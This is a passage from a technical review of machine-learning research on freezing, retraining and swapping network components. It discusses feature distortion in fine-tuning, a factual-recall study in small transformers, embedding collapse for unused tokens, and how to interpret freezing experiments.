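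Now suppose the inputs stay the same and every correct answer is multiplied by a number t. Replacing v₀ with t·v₀ solves the new task, but retraining only the first layer may fail. For instance, if t is −1 and all the weights in v₀ are positive, the correct answers are now negative, but the network can't produce a negative output whatever B is.

These proofs concern what a layer could express with the right weights. They explain why retraining the wrong block can fail, but not why retraining the whole network should do worse than retraining the right block, since the whole network can express any solution that one block can. The extra freedom hurts only because many different solutions fit the retraining data.

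### How training every layer can distort good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed this harm in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They started from pretrained features, trained on in-distribution (ID) data without any labels from the new distribution, and tested on both ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

For a network vᵀBx with squared error, the gradient for the feature weights is

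∇L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

where each row of X is a training input and Y holds the correct answers. The factor X at the end means that training changes how the features respond only to directions of the input that occur in the training data. The features stay the same in all other directions, but the head, which serves every direction, changes too.

In an invented example, the correct answer for an input (x₁, x₂) is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has found a perfect feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head multiplies this feature by a single weight v, which should be 1 but starts at 0. x₂ is 0 in all the training examples.

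- If only the head trains, v rises to 1 and the network is right for every input.
- If both parts train in very small steps, v and b₁ rise together until their product is 1, which happens at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The weight b₂ is still 1, so the answer for the input (0, 1) is 0.79 instead of 1.

Stopping early does not help in this example, since v is below 0.79 at every earlier step. Kumar and colleagues prove that, when the features are good enough and the shift is large enough, full fine-tuning does worse on OOD data at every point during training than training the head alone. They propose training the head first and then the whole network. In the example, v would already be 1 when the second stage began, so no error would be left to change the features.

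They compared the three procedures on six ID datasets and ten OOD test sets.

| Procedure | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training the head first gave the best out-of-distribution score on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was Entity-30, where training only the head scored 63.2 per cent and training the head first scored 62.3 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

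Full fine-tuning beat training only the head on the two out-of-distribution datasets that closely imitate the original data. On one of them, CIFAR-10.1, it scored 92.3 per cent against 82.7. It also scored higher on Living-17, with 71 per cent against 66, when the researchers started from weaker pretrained features. Freezing therefore helps when the features are good and the shift is large.

Direct measurements of the features only partly support the theory. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images about 13 per cent further than those of OOD images. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the OOD features also moved a good deal, unlike in the simplified model. Training the head first cut both movements to roughly a twentieth of their size.

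Feature distortion can also make the end-to-end reference used to account for the gap unreliable. If the reference starts with a random head and has few examples from the new distribution, training may damage its features and make it score too low. The reference gap then looks too small, and the features' share can turn negative. Training the reference's head first would reduce this risk.

### Tests beyond image classifiers

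Recent work on robots supports the link between the type of change and the layers that need retraining. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They fine-tuned one region of each model at a time and measured how far its weights shifted, relative to their original size. In all five models, the image part shifted most after a change in appearance, the language part shifted most after a change in instructions, and new objects mainly affected the image part and the part that produces movements.

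Syed and colleagues describe this distance as only a proxy for how much a region needs to adapt. A region could move a long way and still improve the robot's behaviour very little. They added small trainable modules mainly where a forecast of these distances was high, and froze regions where it was low. With this method, a robot arm succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts after a change of instructions, against 22 with full fine-tuning, which trained about 2,500 times as many weights. On five new scenes without further training, it succeeded in 11 to 23 of 30 attempts, against 2 to 11 after full fine-tuning.

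Retraining only layers near the output can be a misleading test of what the frozen weights contain. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studies networks that approximate solutions to the equations of physics. Retraining only the head and the normalisation layers, which rescale features, was no better than training a new network from scratch. However, freezing all the pretrained weights and adding small trainable modules alongside them gave an error of 0.0412 on new shapes, close to the 0.0387 of full fine-tuning. The benefit depended on the pretraining, so the frozen weights held useful information that retraining the head did not use. Each figure comes from a single draw of the training data.

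Some researchers choose which layers to retrain from measurements instead of retraining each block in turn. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026) describes a vision transformer that searches telescope images for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. The researchers first trained the network on simulated images. To adapt it to real ones, they fitted a probe to each of its 12 blocks and measured how much each block's features changed during fine-tuning. Blocks 10 to 12 changed most. Blocks 1 and 2 also changed substantially, but probes could not yet separate the classes from their features. The researchers froze blocks 1 to 8 and retrained the rest. This choice assumes that a block is worth retraining only if a probe can already separate the classes from its features. But on corrupted images, the first block was the best one to retrain,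 even though the classes emerge much later in the network.

Freezing more layers is also an unreliable way to preserve a network's earlier abilities, although it is commonly advised. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) tested it on networks that locate and name objects in images, using seven series of runs that froze the network to different depths. In three of the seven, the deepest stage of retraining was not the most damaging, and in one architecture the expected order reversed. Depth predicted the damage only when the researchers also accounted for how well each network had learned its new task. On one dataset, doing so raised the share of the variation they could explain from 5 to 80 per cent.

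## Which components make a small language model fail in new contexts?

A language model can recall a fact in the contexts it trained on and still get it wrong in a new one. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) looked for the components responsible. They trained small language models on artificial sequences, which let them control every fact and context, and then retrained the models with selected components taken from a model that worked. Replacing one component removed some kinds of error, but removing factual recall errors usually required replacing two at once, so neither component alone causes them.

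### The components of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. A transformer does this with four kinds of component:

- The embedding E is a table with one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It converts the input tokens into features.
- Attention carries information between positions. At each position, the network assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, and adds up their information in those proportions. These weights form the attention pattern.
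- The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the features at each position separately.
- The unembedding U, which is the head, is another table with one list of numbers per token. It gives every possible next token a score.

Each layer contains attention and an MLP, both with skip connections, so the features y change in two steps:

y ← y + attention(y), then y ← y + MLP(y)

The attention pattern is softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where the queries Q and keys K are linear transformations of the features, and d is the width of each query and key. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Two other sets of weights, for values and outputs, determine what information attention carries.

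### Facts placed in templates

A fact in these experiments is a pair of tokens, a source and a target, comparable to "Paris" and "France". A template sets the positions of the two tokens, with the source in the first half of the sequence and the target in the second. It also specifies how to fill the remaining positions, by giving the probability of each filler token after the previous one. The main experiments used 100 facts, 10 templates, three distinct filler tokens and sequences of 50 tokens.

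Diversity is the fraction of templates in which each fact appears during training. The 100 facts and 10 templates make 1,000 combinations. At a diversity of 0.1, each fact appears in one template, so the network trains on 100 combinations and never sees the other 900. At 0.9, it trains on 900. Each fact and each template appears about equally often at every diversity, so only the combinations change. The OOD test uses facts and templates that each appeared in training, but never together.

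Behnia and colleagues used three layouts. The templates differed only in the positions of the fact, only in the filler rule, or in both. In each test, the network received the first half of a sequence and generated the second half, which they scored in three ways:

- Factual recall is the share of completions in which the correct target is the only fact token. A wrong target, a missing target or an extra fact token counts as a failure.
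- Position accuracy is the average of two numbers. One is 1 if the target position holds any fact token and 0 otherwise, and the other is the share of the remaining positions that hold filler tokens.
- Statistical loss measures how far the network's probabilities p for the filler tokens are from the template's true probabilities q. It is the average of Σ p log(p/q) over the filler positions, and 0 is perfect.

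A network can succeed on recall but score poorly on position accuracy if it writes the correct target one place too early. Recall ignores position, but position accuracy is only about 48 per cent because the target position holds filler and one of the other 24 positions holds a fact token. A network that writes only filler scores 50 per cent for position accuracy and 0 for recall, so a position accuracy near 50 per cent is very poor.

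### How diversity affects the whole network

At a diversity of 0.2 or less, four-layer networks trained end to end recalled the training combinations almost perfectly but made severe factual errors on new ones. But in the one layout where every template put the fact in the same positions, low diversity only slightly delayed learning.

Networks trained at high diversity learned more slowly. After about 3,000 training steps they were still learning, so networks trained at intermediate diversity had the best recall. By 16,000 steps the high-diversity networks had caught up, while most of the low-diversity ones had made little further progress. Networks with one layer and with ten followed the same pattern. Deeper networks learned faster but still failed at the lowest diversities.

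Behnia and colleagues argue that the low-diversity failure comes from training rather than from a lack of capacity. The loss over all combinations is the sum of two parts:

L(all) = L(seen) + L(unseen)

Training at high diversity finds weights that minimise both parts. Those weights also minimise L(seen), so training at low diversity could in principle have found them, but it found other weights that fit the seen combinations just as well. The same thing happened in a smaller experiment with three facts, three templates and a one-layer network. The network recalled every fact in new templates after high-diversity training but not after low-diversity training. Since a good solution exists at every diversity, we can ask which components fail to reach it.

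### Swapping the features and the unembedding

Behnia and colleagues first tested two networks, one trained at a diversity of 0.1 and the other at 0.9. In each network, they froze everything except the unembedding, reset the unembedding to random weights, and retrained it on data with the other network's diversity. The table compares the retrained and original networks' performance on new combinations.

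| Features trained at | Unembedding trained at 0.1 | Unembedding trained at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Poor (original network) | Only marginally better |
| 0.9 | Perfect | Good (original network) |

Features learned at low diversity gained little from a new unembedding, even though its training data covered most of the combinations that the original network had never seen. In image classifiers with misleading backgrounds, by contrast, a new last layer usually recovers most of the lost accuracy. Features learned at high diversity performed perfectly with an unembedding trained on one template per fact.

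With high-diversity features, resetting and retraining the unembedding did no visible harm, even when the retraining data was poor, so the procedure itself probably did not cause the failure with low-diversity features.

Training at low diversity fails to find a good solution from a random start, and it also moves a network away from a good solution it already has. When the researchers unfroze the high-diversity features and trained them together with the unembedding at a diversity of 0.1, performance fell. A one-layer network that started from high-diversity weights also lost accuracy on all three measures as it trained at low diversity.

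The test shows that a linear unembedding cannot get the answer from the low-diversity features at the position where the network must predict it. The information may still be present elsewhere. In the layout where only the positions differed, Behnia and colleagues found that features at the source position grouped mainly by fact, for both new and old combinations. Higher diversity weakened the grouping by template and left the grouping by fact largely unchanged. But each fact has its own source token, so features at that position would tend to group by fact even if the network had learned nothing about targets. To recall the fact, the network must also carry that information to the target position and convert it into the right token.

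### Replacing one component at a time

A crossed test treats everything below the unembedding as one block. To examine the components within that block, Behnia and colleagues used a well-trained network with a diversity of 0.9 as a donor. They started a new network from the donor's initial weights, replaced one or more components with the donor's trained versions, and trained the rest on low-diversity data. Both networks used the same facts and templates.

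The researchers copied and froze the donor's weights for the embedding, the MLPs and the unembedding. For attention, they ran the donor on each input and replaced the new network's attention patterns with the donor's, a form of activation patching that continued throughout training.

The table gives results on new combinations in the hardest layout, where both the positions and the filler rule varied. The networks had trained for 10,000 of their 30,000 steps at a diversity of 0.1, and each figure is an average over three runs.

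| Components from the donor | Factual recall | Position accuracy | Statistical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 54.5% | 0.74 |
| MLPs | 36.7% | 57.1% | 0.64 |
| Unembedding | 60.0% | 58.8% | 0.75 |
| Attention patterns | 32.0% | 97.1% | 0.17 |
| Embedding | 5.4% | 99.4% | 0.01 |
| Embedding and unembedding | 88.8% | 99.5% | 0.00 |
| Attention patterns and unembedding | 83.5% | 99.1% | 0.11 |
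| All three | 96.3% | 99.9% | 0.00 |

Using either the donor's attention patterns or its embedding almost completely repaired position accuracy. The embedding also removed nearly all the statistical loss, and the attention patterns removed about three quarters of it. The unembedding and the MLPs made little difference to either measure.

The embedding and the attention patterns each lowered factual recall when used alone, even though they repaired everything else. Adding the unembedding to either one raised recall to more than 80 per cent. The unembedding alone raised recall by 12 points at this stage, but the researchers report that it did not help by the end of training, so it had only made learning faster.

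Without any donor components, the low-diversity network recalled the right target almost half the time, yet its position accuracy was close to that of a network that writes only filler. It may often have written the correct target where the fact's one training template would have placed it. That behaviour would count as correct recall, and it would disappear once good embeddings or attention patterns made the network follow the current template. This could explain part of the fall in recall from 47.6 to 5.4 per cent, but checking it would require measuring recall at the correct position only.

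The unembedding also accounts for the slow learning at high diversity. In ordinary training, recall took longer to develop as diversity rose from 0.5 to 0.9, but it improved at about the same pace at every diversity level when the donor's unembedding was frozen in place. The slow start at high diversity and the lasting failure at low diversity therefore have different explanations, although the unembedding contributes to both.

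### What a patched attention pattern contains

Replacing the attention patterns is a bigger intervention than copying the attention weights. The donor network computes its patterns from features that depend on its embedding, MLPs and earlier attention layers, so the patched network receives the combined result of many donor components, recomputed for each input. The donor must also run during the test, whereas a network with a frozen embedding can run on its own.

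The researchers also copied and froze the query, key, value and output weights, but this had only a limited effect. Query and key weights produce good attention patterns only if they receive suitable features, and in these networks the features came from components that were training on low-diversity data. The attention result in the table is therefore evidence that the network attended to the wrong positions, not that its attention weights were at fault. Patching the attention patterns had less effect in a one-layer network, where the patterns depend on much less computation.

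The method comes from *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), in which Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained eight-layer models on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. Early in training, the models learned which attributes were common, then made no visible progress for a long time before learning which ones belonged to which person.

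To find out what happened during this plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved a reference model at several stages of training and trained new models using its attention patterns. With patterns from after the plateau, new models learned the facts without a plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the reference model was then attending to the type of attribute and neglecting the name. The result of a patching experiment can therefore depend heavily on when the reference model is saved.

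Two features of the design by Behnia and colleagues make their replacements more likely to work. First, the new network starts from the same initial weights as the donor, so its trainable parts may fit the donated ones more easily than the parts of an unrelated network would. Second, the donor has trained on most of the test combinations. For each fact, its training data included at least eight of the nine templates that are new to the low-diversity network. In this respect the donor is like the end-to-end reference used earlier to account for the generalisation gap, and the experiment shows where the donor's extra training makes a difference.

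### An apparent conflict between the two tests

Behnia and colleagues conclude from the component tests that no set of feature-producing modules restores factual recall without the donor's unembedding. But in the crossed test, they froze all the features from the high-diversity network, trained a new unembedding at low diversity, and got perfect recall. They note that the crossed test is a special case of the component tests, in which every module except the unembedding comes from the donor.

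The appendices suggest how both results can hold. Without a donated unembedding, the component tests they list donate only the MLPs, the attention patterns or the embedding, so other parts of the feature computation still trained at low diversity. For example, a network with the donor's embedding still trained its own attention and MLPs, and one with the donor's attention patterns still trained the value and output weights, which determine what information attention carries. In the crossed test, nothing below the unembedding could change.

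Good features can deteriorate when they train at low diversity, as the experiments showed. The feature module can tie each fact to its one template, because doing so doesn't hurt performance on the training data. Freezing all the features prevents this. Freezing the donor's unembedding may also prevent it, by fixing in advance what the features must look like for each target token. The features must then produce a pattern that already works across templates, although they also need the donor's embedding or attention patterns to produce it in a new context.

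The claim about factual recall should therefore be narrower. Recall requires the donor's unembedding, together with its embedding or attention patterns, when some of the feature modules are trained on low-diversity data. But the unembedding can itself be trained on low-diversity data if all the feature modules come from the donor. Adding the donor's feature modules one by one, always with a newly trained unembedding, would show how many must come from the donor before recall returns.

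### When the blame cannot be divided

As in the earlier breakdown of the gap, the share attributed to each component can depend on the order in which components are replaced. The recall results show how large this effect can be. Four of the scores form a two-by-two table.

| | New network's own unembedding | Donor's unembedding |
|---|---|---|
| New network's own embedding | 47.6% | 60.0% |
| Donor's embedding | 5.4% | 88.8% |

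If the two components contributed independently, their separate gains would add up to their joint gain. The interaction term measures how far this is from being true. Write A₀ for recall with neither donated component, A(E) and A(U) for recall with one, and A(E,U) for recall with both:

I = [A(E,U) − A₀] − [A(E) − A₀] − [A(U) − A₀]

The joint gain is 41.2 points. The donor's embedding alone changes recall by −42.2 points and its unembedding alone by +12.4, so

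I = 41.2 − (−42.2) − 12.4 = 71.0 points

The interaction is larger than the 41.2-point gain from replacing both components. Replacing the unembedding first would attribute a gain of 12.4 points to it and 28.8 to the embedding. Replacing the embedding first would attribute a loss of 42.2 points to it and a gain of 83.4 to the unembedding. The total is the same either way, but each component's contribution differs by 71.0 points. This difference always equals the size of the interaction, so the order of replacement matters unless the interaction is zero.

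Averaging the results from the two orders would give one figure for each component, 47.9 points for the unembedding and −6.7 for the embedding. This splits the interaction between them by convention but does not remove it. The negative figure would also mislead anyone trying to repair the network, because the donor's embedding adds 28.8 points once the unembedding is good.

The donor's embedding lowers recall with one unembedding and raises it with the other. These effects would stay opposite on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order, such as logarithms or odds, so the embedding's contribution can't be constant on any of them. The interaction therefore doesn't come from measuring recall in percentages either.

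Research on circuits, the small sets of network components that carry out a particular task, has a similar problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers a component C that works only if A and B are both correct. In a failing run where both are wrong, restoring only one has no effect, so testing them one at a time would miss both. Damaging either one in a working run, however, breaks the output.

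If C needs only one of A and B (an OR relation), restoring either one is enough, and damaging just one has no effect because the other compensates. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third case, an "adder", in which the contributions sum. It also proves that tests that only restore components cannot recover all of an AND relation, where C needs both A and B, and that tests that only damage components cannot recover all of an OR relation.

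The interaction term distinguishes between AND, OR and additive relations. Suppose the output scores 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, and the network starts with both A and B wrong. An AND relation then gives an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, an OR relation gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and an additive relation gives 0. Factual recall resembles the AND case, although the real components also change each other's training and can do harm.

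Position accuracy resembles the OR case. With the donor's unembedding in place throughout, accuracy was 58.8 per cent before any other replacement. Adding the donor's attention patterns raised it by 40.4 points, adding the embedding raised it by 40.7, and adding both raised it by 41.2. The interaction is therefore −39.9 points, partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. Either replacement repairs the error, so the success of one does not show that the other component was working properly.

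Giving a failing network one good component at a time is a restoring test, so it is prone to miss joint bottlenecks, where performance recovers only if several components are replaced together. The complementary experiment would put a component from the low-diversity network into the high-diversity one and measure how much performance drops. Testing every combination takes eight networks for three components and sixteen for four, before any repeated runs.

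### Symbols that never appeared in training

In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) also found problems at the embedding and the unembedding, but for entirely new tokens. They trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?", in which each symbol was a single token. The models wrote out their reasoning step by step before answering, so they had to copy symbols from the question.

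The researchers drew the training symbols from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 tokens and held back another 100 for testing. All the models did well with familiar symbols. An ordinary transformer failed even when the only new symbol was the one in the query, because it had learned never to output that token. It left the new symbol out of its reasoning or replaced it with a familiar one.

To make copying easier, Lazić and colleagues added attention heads that pass input embeddings directly to the last layer. With these heads and enough different symbols in training, the models could handle one new symbol in the query. They still failed when every symbol in the problem was new, no matter how many symbols they had trained on.

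The researchers trace much of this failure to a collapse of the unembeddings. Their transformers use the same table for embedding and unembedding, and during training the entries for unused tokens became nearly identical. The network could then hardly tell one new symbol from another. For plain gradient descent with weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), they prove that the entries Wᵢ and Wⱼ of two unused tokens satisfy

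‖Wⱼ − Wᵢ‖ after a step ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × ‖Wⱼ − Wᵢ‖ before it

Here η is the size of the training step, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and r is the greatest possible length of the feature vector. The highest probability that the network gives to either token on any training example is p. The distance shrinks whenever r²p is less than λ. As the network learns that the tokens never occur, p approaches zero, so r²p eventually falls below λ.

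Weight decay can't be the whole cause, because the collapse also occurred without it in training with AdamW, which the proof does not cover. Training probably contributes by pushing the entries of all unused tokens away from the features the network produces. The push is in almost the same direction for every unused token, so the entries may come to share that direction even if nothing pulls them towards zero.

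Lazić and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse. The table summarises how the models coped with new symbols.

| Treatment of the shared table | Ordinary transformer | With copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | Failed | Worked for one new symbol with enough training symbols; failed when all were new |
| Frozen at its random starting values | Worked with enough training symbols | Worked better, or with fewer training symbols |
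| Reset every 100 steps throughout training | Worked with enough training symbols | Worked |
| Reset every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps only | Failed once the resets stopped | Worked except with the fewest training symbols |

The temporary resets are another example of a joint repair. When all the symbols were new, neither the resets nor the copying heads were sufficient alone, but together they usually were. This was true even though the unembeddings collapsed again after the resets stopped, reaching an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. Lazić and colleagues suggest that the copying heads had learned to focus so sharply on single tokens that the small remaining differences between unembeddings were enough.

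In both studies, more varied training data helped, and a good solution at one end of the network was not always enough. Behnia and colleagues froze components that had already learned from varied data, so a successful repair could draw on that knowledge. But Lazić and colleagues froze tables of random numbers, which could only give different tokens distinct entries and prevent the harm that training would have done. Because one table served as both embedding and unembedding, their experiment doesn't show which end of the network benefited from the freeze. They also found that freezing only the entries for the logical symbols worked less well than freezing the whole table, a result they did not expect and do not explain.

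The collapse also appears in models that people use. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, has 99 unused tokens in its vocabulary of 262,144. In the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter model, the embeddings of these unused tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for a random sample of ordinary tokens. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01.

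When the researchers fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, it reached about 90 per cent accuracy in under 500 steps with letters or adjectives as symbols, and in about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens. Collapse may explain the delay, but the model had also already learned from letters and adjectives in pretraining. Giving the unused tokens new, well-separated embeddings before fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

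### The cost of frozen embeddings on ordinary text

Freezing the table helps with new symbols because it stops the network from storing anything in the entries. But what the network stores there is useful on ordinary text. Lazić and colleagues trained transformers with 4, 8, 12 and 16 layers on C4, a large collection of web pages, and found considerably higher validation loss with frozen tables. They therefore doubt that freezing is practical for general-purpose models.

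They froze the input and output ends together. Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, froze only the input. The study trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One model learned its embeddings. The other four used a fixed code for each token, based on the token's number in 16-digit binary, repeated to fill the 2,048 input dimensions. All five had a separate, trainable unembedding.

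| Test | Learned embeddings | Fixed codes, range of four models |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predict the last word of a passage) | 47.7% | 42.3–44.5% |
| HellaSwag (choose the best continuation) | 57.8% | 51.4–53.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 72.7% | 70.5–71.5% |

Models with fixed codes scored 3 to 5 points lower on LAMBADA, 4 to 6 lower on HellaSwag and 1 to 2 lower on PIQA than models with a learned table. Each model was trained only once, so the smallest differences could be chance. The models also differ in ways other than freezing. The codes vary in at most 16 directions, while a learned table can use all 2,048. The codes were also much larger. A token with eight 1s in its code had an input vector of length 32, while ordinary embeddings start at about 0.9. Rescaling the codes to that size reduced the LAMBADA gap from 5.0 to 3.2 points without any training of the inputs.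 Testing a frozen table of random numbers at full width and the same scale would better isolate the effect of freezing.

The disadvantage of fixed codes was harder to detect in smaller models. Bochkov also trained models of about 0.5 billion parameters, with three runs for each kind of input. Validation perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, averaged 2.36 with fixed codes and 2.44 with learned embeddings. Runs of the same kind differed by almost 5 per cent, so this small difference means little. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025), his earlier paper, reports nearly identical training-loss curves for frozen and trainable embeddings in a model of 0.5 billion parameters.

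These results contrast with the marked loss on C4, where the models were also small. The unembedding may explain the difference, since it was frozen in the C4 models. But the studies also used different data and different kinds of frozen table, so this is a guess. Testing it would require another two-by-two experiment, with separate input and output tables, each either frozen or trainable.

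## What is learned by freezing layers during training or moving features between models?

Freezing the lower layers and retraining the upper ones tests what the network can learn from a finished set of features. Freezing a layer while the rest of the network trains tests whether that layer had to change for the training to work. The two tests can give different results for the same layer. In one language model, the lower layers apparently had to change during training, yet copying them into a second model made that model slightly worse.

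### Freezing during training

Freezing layers partway through training began largely as a way to save computation. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) compared each layer's features during training with its features at the end, and found that the lower layers generally settled into their final form first. They therefore tried "Freeze Training", in which layer n of a network with L layers stops learning after a fraction n/L of the training time. On CIFAR-10 this saved computation and also seemed to improve test accuracy, in curves averaged over ten runs. The researchers compared the effect to early stopping, with a different stopping point for each layer. Later work has mostly aimed to save computation. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) describes methods for automatically choosing when to freeze each layer, and proposals to store the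 outputs of frozen layers to avoid recomputing them.

Freezing a layer that has already settled reveals little about whether it had to change earlier. Freezing it early is a stronger test, but the results can vary a lot between runs. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment on a two-layer transformer in which one layer was frozen for the first 1,000 steps. The unfrozen network learned an addition task after 19,500 steps. Freezing the output layer raised this to 33,500 steps, and freezing the input layer lowered it to 11,500. In a rerun with a different random seed, both freezes delayed learning. The first run alone might have suggested that early changes to the input layer slow learning.

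Intervening during training also has side effects. In an experiment in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), mixing the features of different examples during training delayed learning. The mixing may also have altered the gradients reaching other layers and the optimiser's running averages. The researchers had not ruled out these changes as causes of the delay, so they changed "causal", used in an earlier version of the paper, to "interventional".

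### Necessary, sufficient and transferable

Freezing and copying experiments support three kinds of claim about a component:

- The component's change is **necessary** if the result disappears when this component cannot change and everything else can.
- The component's change is **sufficient** if the result appears when only this component changes.
- The component, or the features it produces, is **transferable** if moving it into another network brings the result along.

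One way to test the first two is to mix a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) calls this model grafting. The experimenter gives a chosen set of weights their fine-tuned values and leaves the rest at their pretrained values. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, extended the method so that the chosen weights can differ from token to token. They fine-tuned four language models on invented films, then asked them to complete sentences about who had starred with whom.

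Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered almost all of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Using them everywhere else gave accuracy near zero, so the models needed them in at least one of those two places. For some models and sentences, either place alone worked well.

Training a particular layer may also be enough in one kind of model but not in another. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's preference, such as a liking for pandas, from training data with no obvious connection to it. Earlier experiments on language models found that training only the first layer was enough for this to happen. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on a model that also takes images. Training all the language layers raised the preference, but training only the first lowered it by 2.58 points.

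### A temporary change of training task

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, combined a test of necessity with a test of transfer while adapting an encoder to French biomedical writing. An encoder is a model that turns text into features for other tasks. Encoders usually train by masked language modelling (MLM), in which the model fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Causal language modelling (CLM) is next-token prediction.

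The encoder had 22 layers and about 150 million parameters. It trained on 10 billion tokens with either CLM or MLM, then on another billion with MLM. The researchers fine-tuned each model on eight biomedical tasks, with nine random seeds, and averaged the F1 scores (F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds). The model that switched to CLM and back scored 61.6 per cent, compared with 58.9 for the model that used MLM throughout.

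To find out where the benefit came from, they first compared features using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of features have the same structure and 0 when they have no linear relationship. For each layer ℓ, they divided the difference between the CLM and MLM models by the difference between two MLM models with different seeds:

r(ℓ) = [1 − CKA(CLM, MLM seed 1)] / [1 − CKA(MLM seed 2, MLM seed 1)]

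A ratio of 1 means the switch changed the layer no more than a new seed would. Layers 0 to 7 had ratios between 5 and 44, while the middle and upper layers were near 1. The upper layers had also changed a great deal, but about equally under either objective. The overall difference between the models lasted too. It had settled after 1.5 billion tokens of the final MLM training, and changed by only 0.6 points over another 8 billion tokens.

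A large change in a layer doesn't prove that the benefit depended on it, so the researchers repeated the training with some layers frozen.

| First phase | Frozen layers | When frozen | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLM | None | – | 58.9% |
| CLM | None | – | 61.6% |
| CLM | 0–7 | First phase | 59.3% |
| CLM | 8–14 | First phase | 61.2% |
| CLM | 0–7 | Final MLM phase | 61.2% |

Freezing the low layers during the causal language modelling (CLM) phase lowered performance by 2.3 points. Freezing the middle layers during that phase, or the low layers after it, lowered performance by only 0.4 points. Touchent and de la Clergerie conclude that the benefit of the CLM phase requires changes to the low layers but not to the middle layers.

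### How far the freeze results go

The results suggest that freezing the low layers removed most of the benefit, but they don't establish the researchers' stronger claim that it eliminated the benefit. The researchers base that claim on the resulting score not differing significantly from the MLM baseline (p = 0.25). A high p-value means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a difference that matters. If the test was two-sided and the errors were roughly normal, a measured difference of 0.4 points with p = 0.25 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.3 to 1.1 points, so as much as 40 per cent of the original 2.7-point benefit could have remained. To show that two scores are practically equal, an experimenter has to choose the largest difference that would not matter and show that the whole interval lies within it.

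Even that statement needs a control that the paper does not report, an MLM run with the low layers frozen. The benefit of CLM is 61.6 − 58.9 = 2.7 points when the low layers are free and 59.3 − M when they are frozen, where M is the score of the missing run. If M is also 58.9, only 0.4 points of the benefit remain. But freezing the low layers might make it harder to learn biomedical French by any method. If M were 57.0, the CLM benefit with frozen low layers would be 2.3 points, almost as large as before, and its source would have to lie outside those layers. Freezing the middle layers lowers the score only slightly, which makes this second case less likely because it suggests that a network can adapt with a third of its layers frozen. The second case is still possible, because layers near the input may matter more for new vocabulary whatever the objective.

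The middle layers were frozen only in the first phase and could still adjust to the altered layers below during a billion tokens of MLM training. Their changes may therefore be necessary at some point, just not during the switch. No run kept layers 15 to 21 frozen, so their changes could be as necessary as those of the low layers. No run tested whether changing the low layers is sufficient, which would require freezing everything except layers 0 to 7 during the CLM phase.

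The nine seeds applied to the fine-tuning on each task. The paper reports no repeats of the longer training under each freeze, so the p-value does not account for variation between runs of that training.

### Training a layer and then resetting it

Freezing a layer stops it from changing while the other layers learn, and also leaves it with its original weights at the end. Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, separated these two effects. They fine-tuned four language models on English mathematics problems. In one condition they froze some layers from the start. In the other they trained every layer, then restored those same layers to their original weights. The table gives accuracy on English problems, averaged over the four models. It was 78.4 per cent before fine-tuning and 80.1 per cent when all layers kept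 their changes.

| Parts held back | Frozen throughout | Trained, then reset |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom 6 and top 2 layers | 79.7% | 80.0% |
| Bottom 8 and top 4 layers | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| All attention, and the MLPs in the bottom 6 and top 2 layers | 79.4% | 79.8% |
| Mainly the middle layers | 78.2% | 78.9% |

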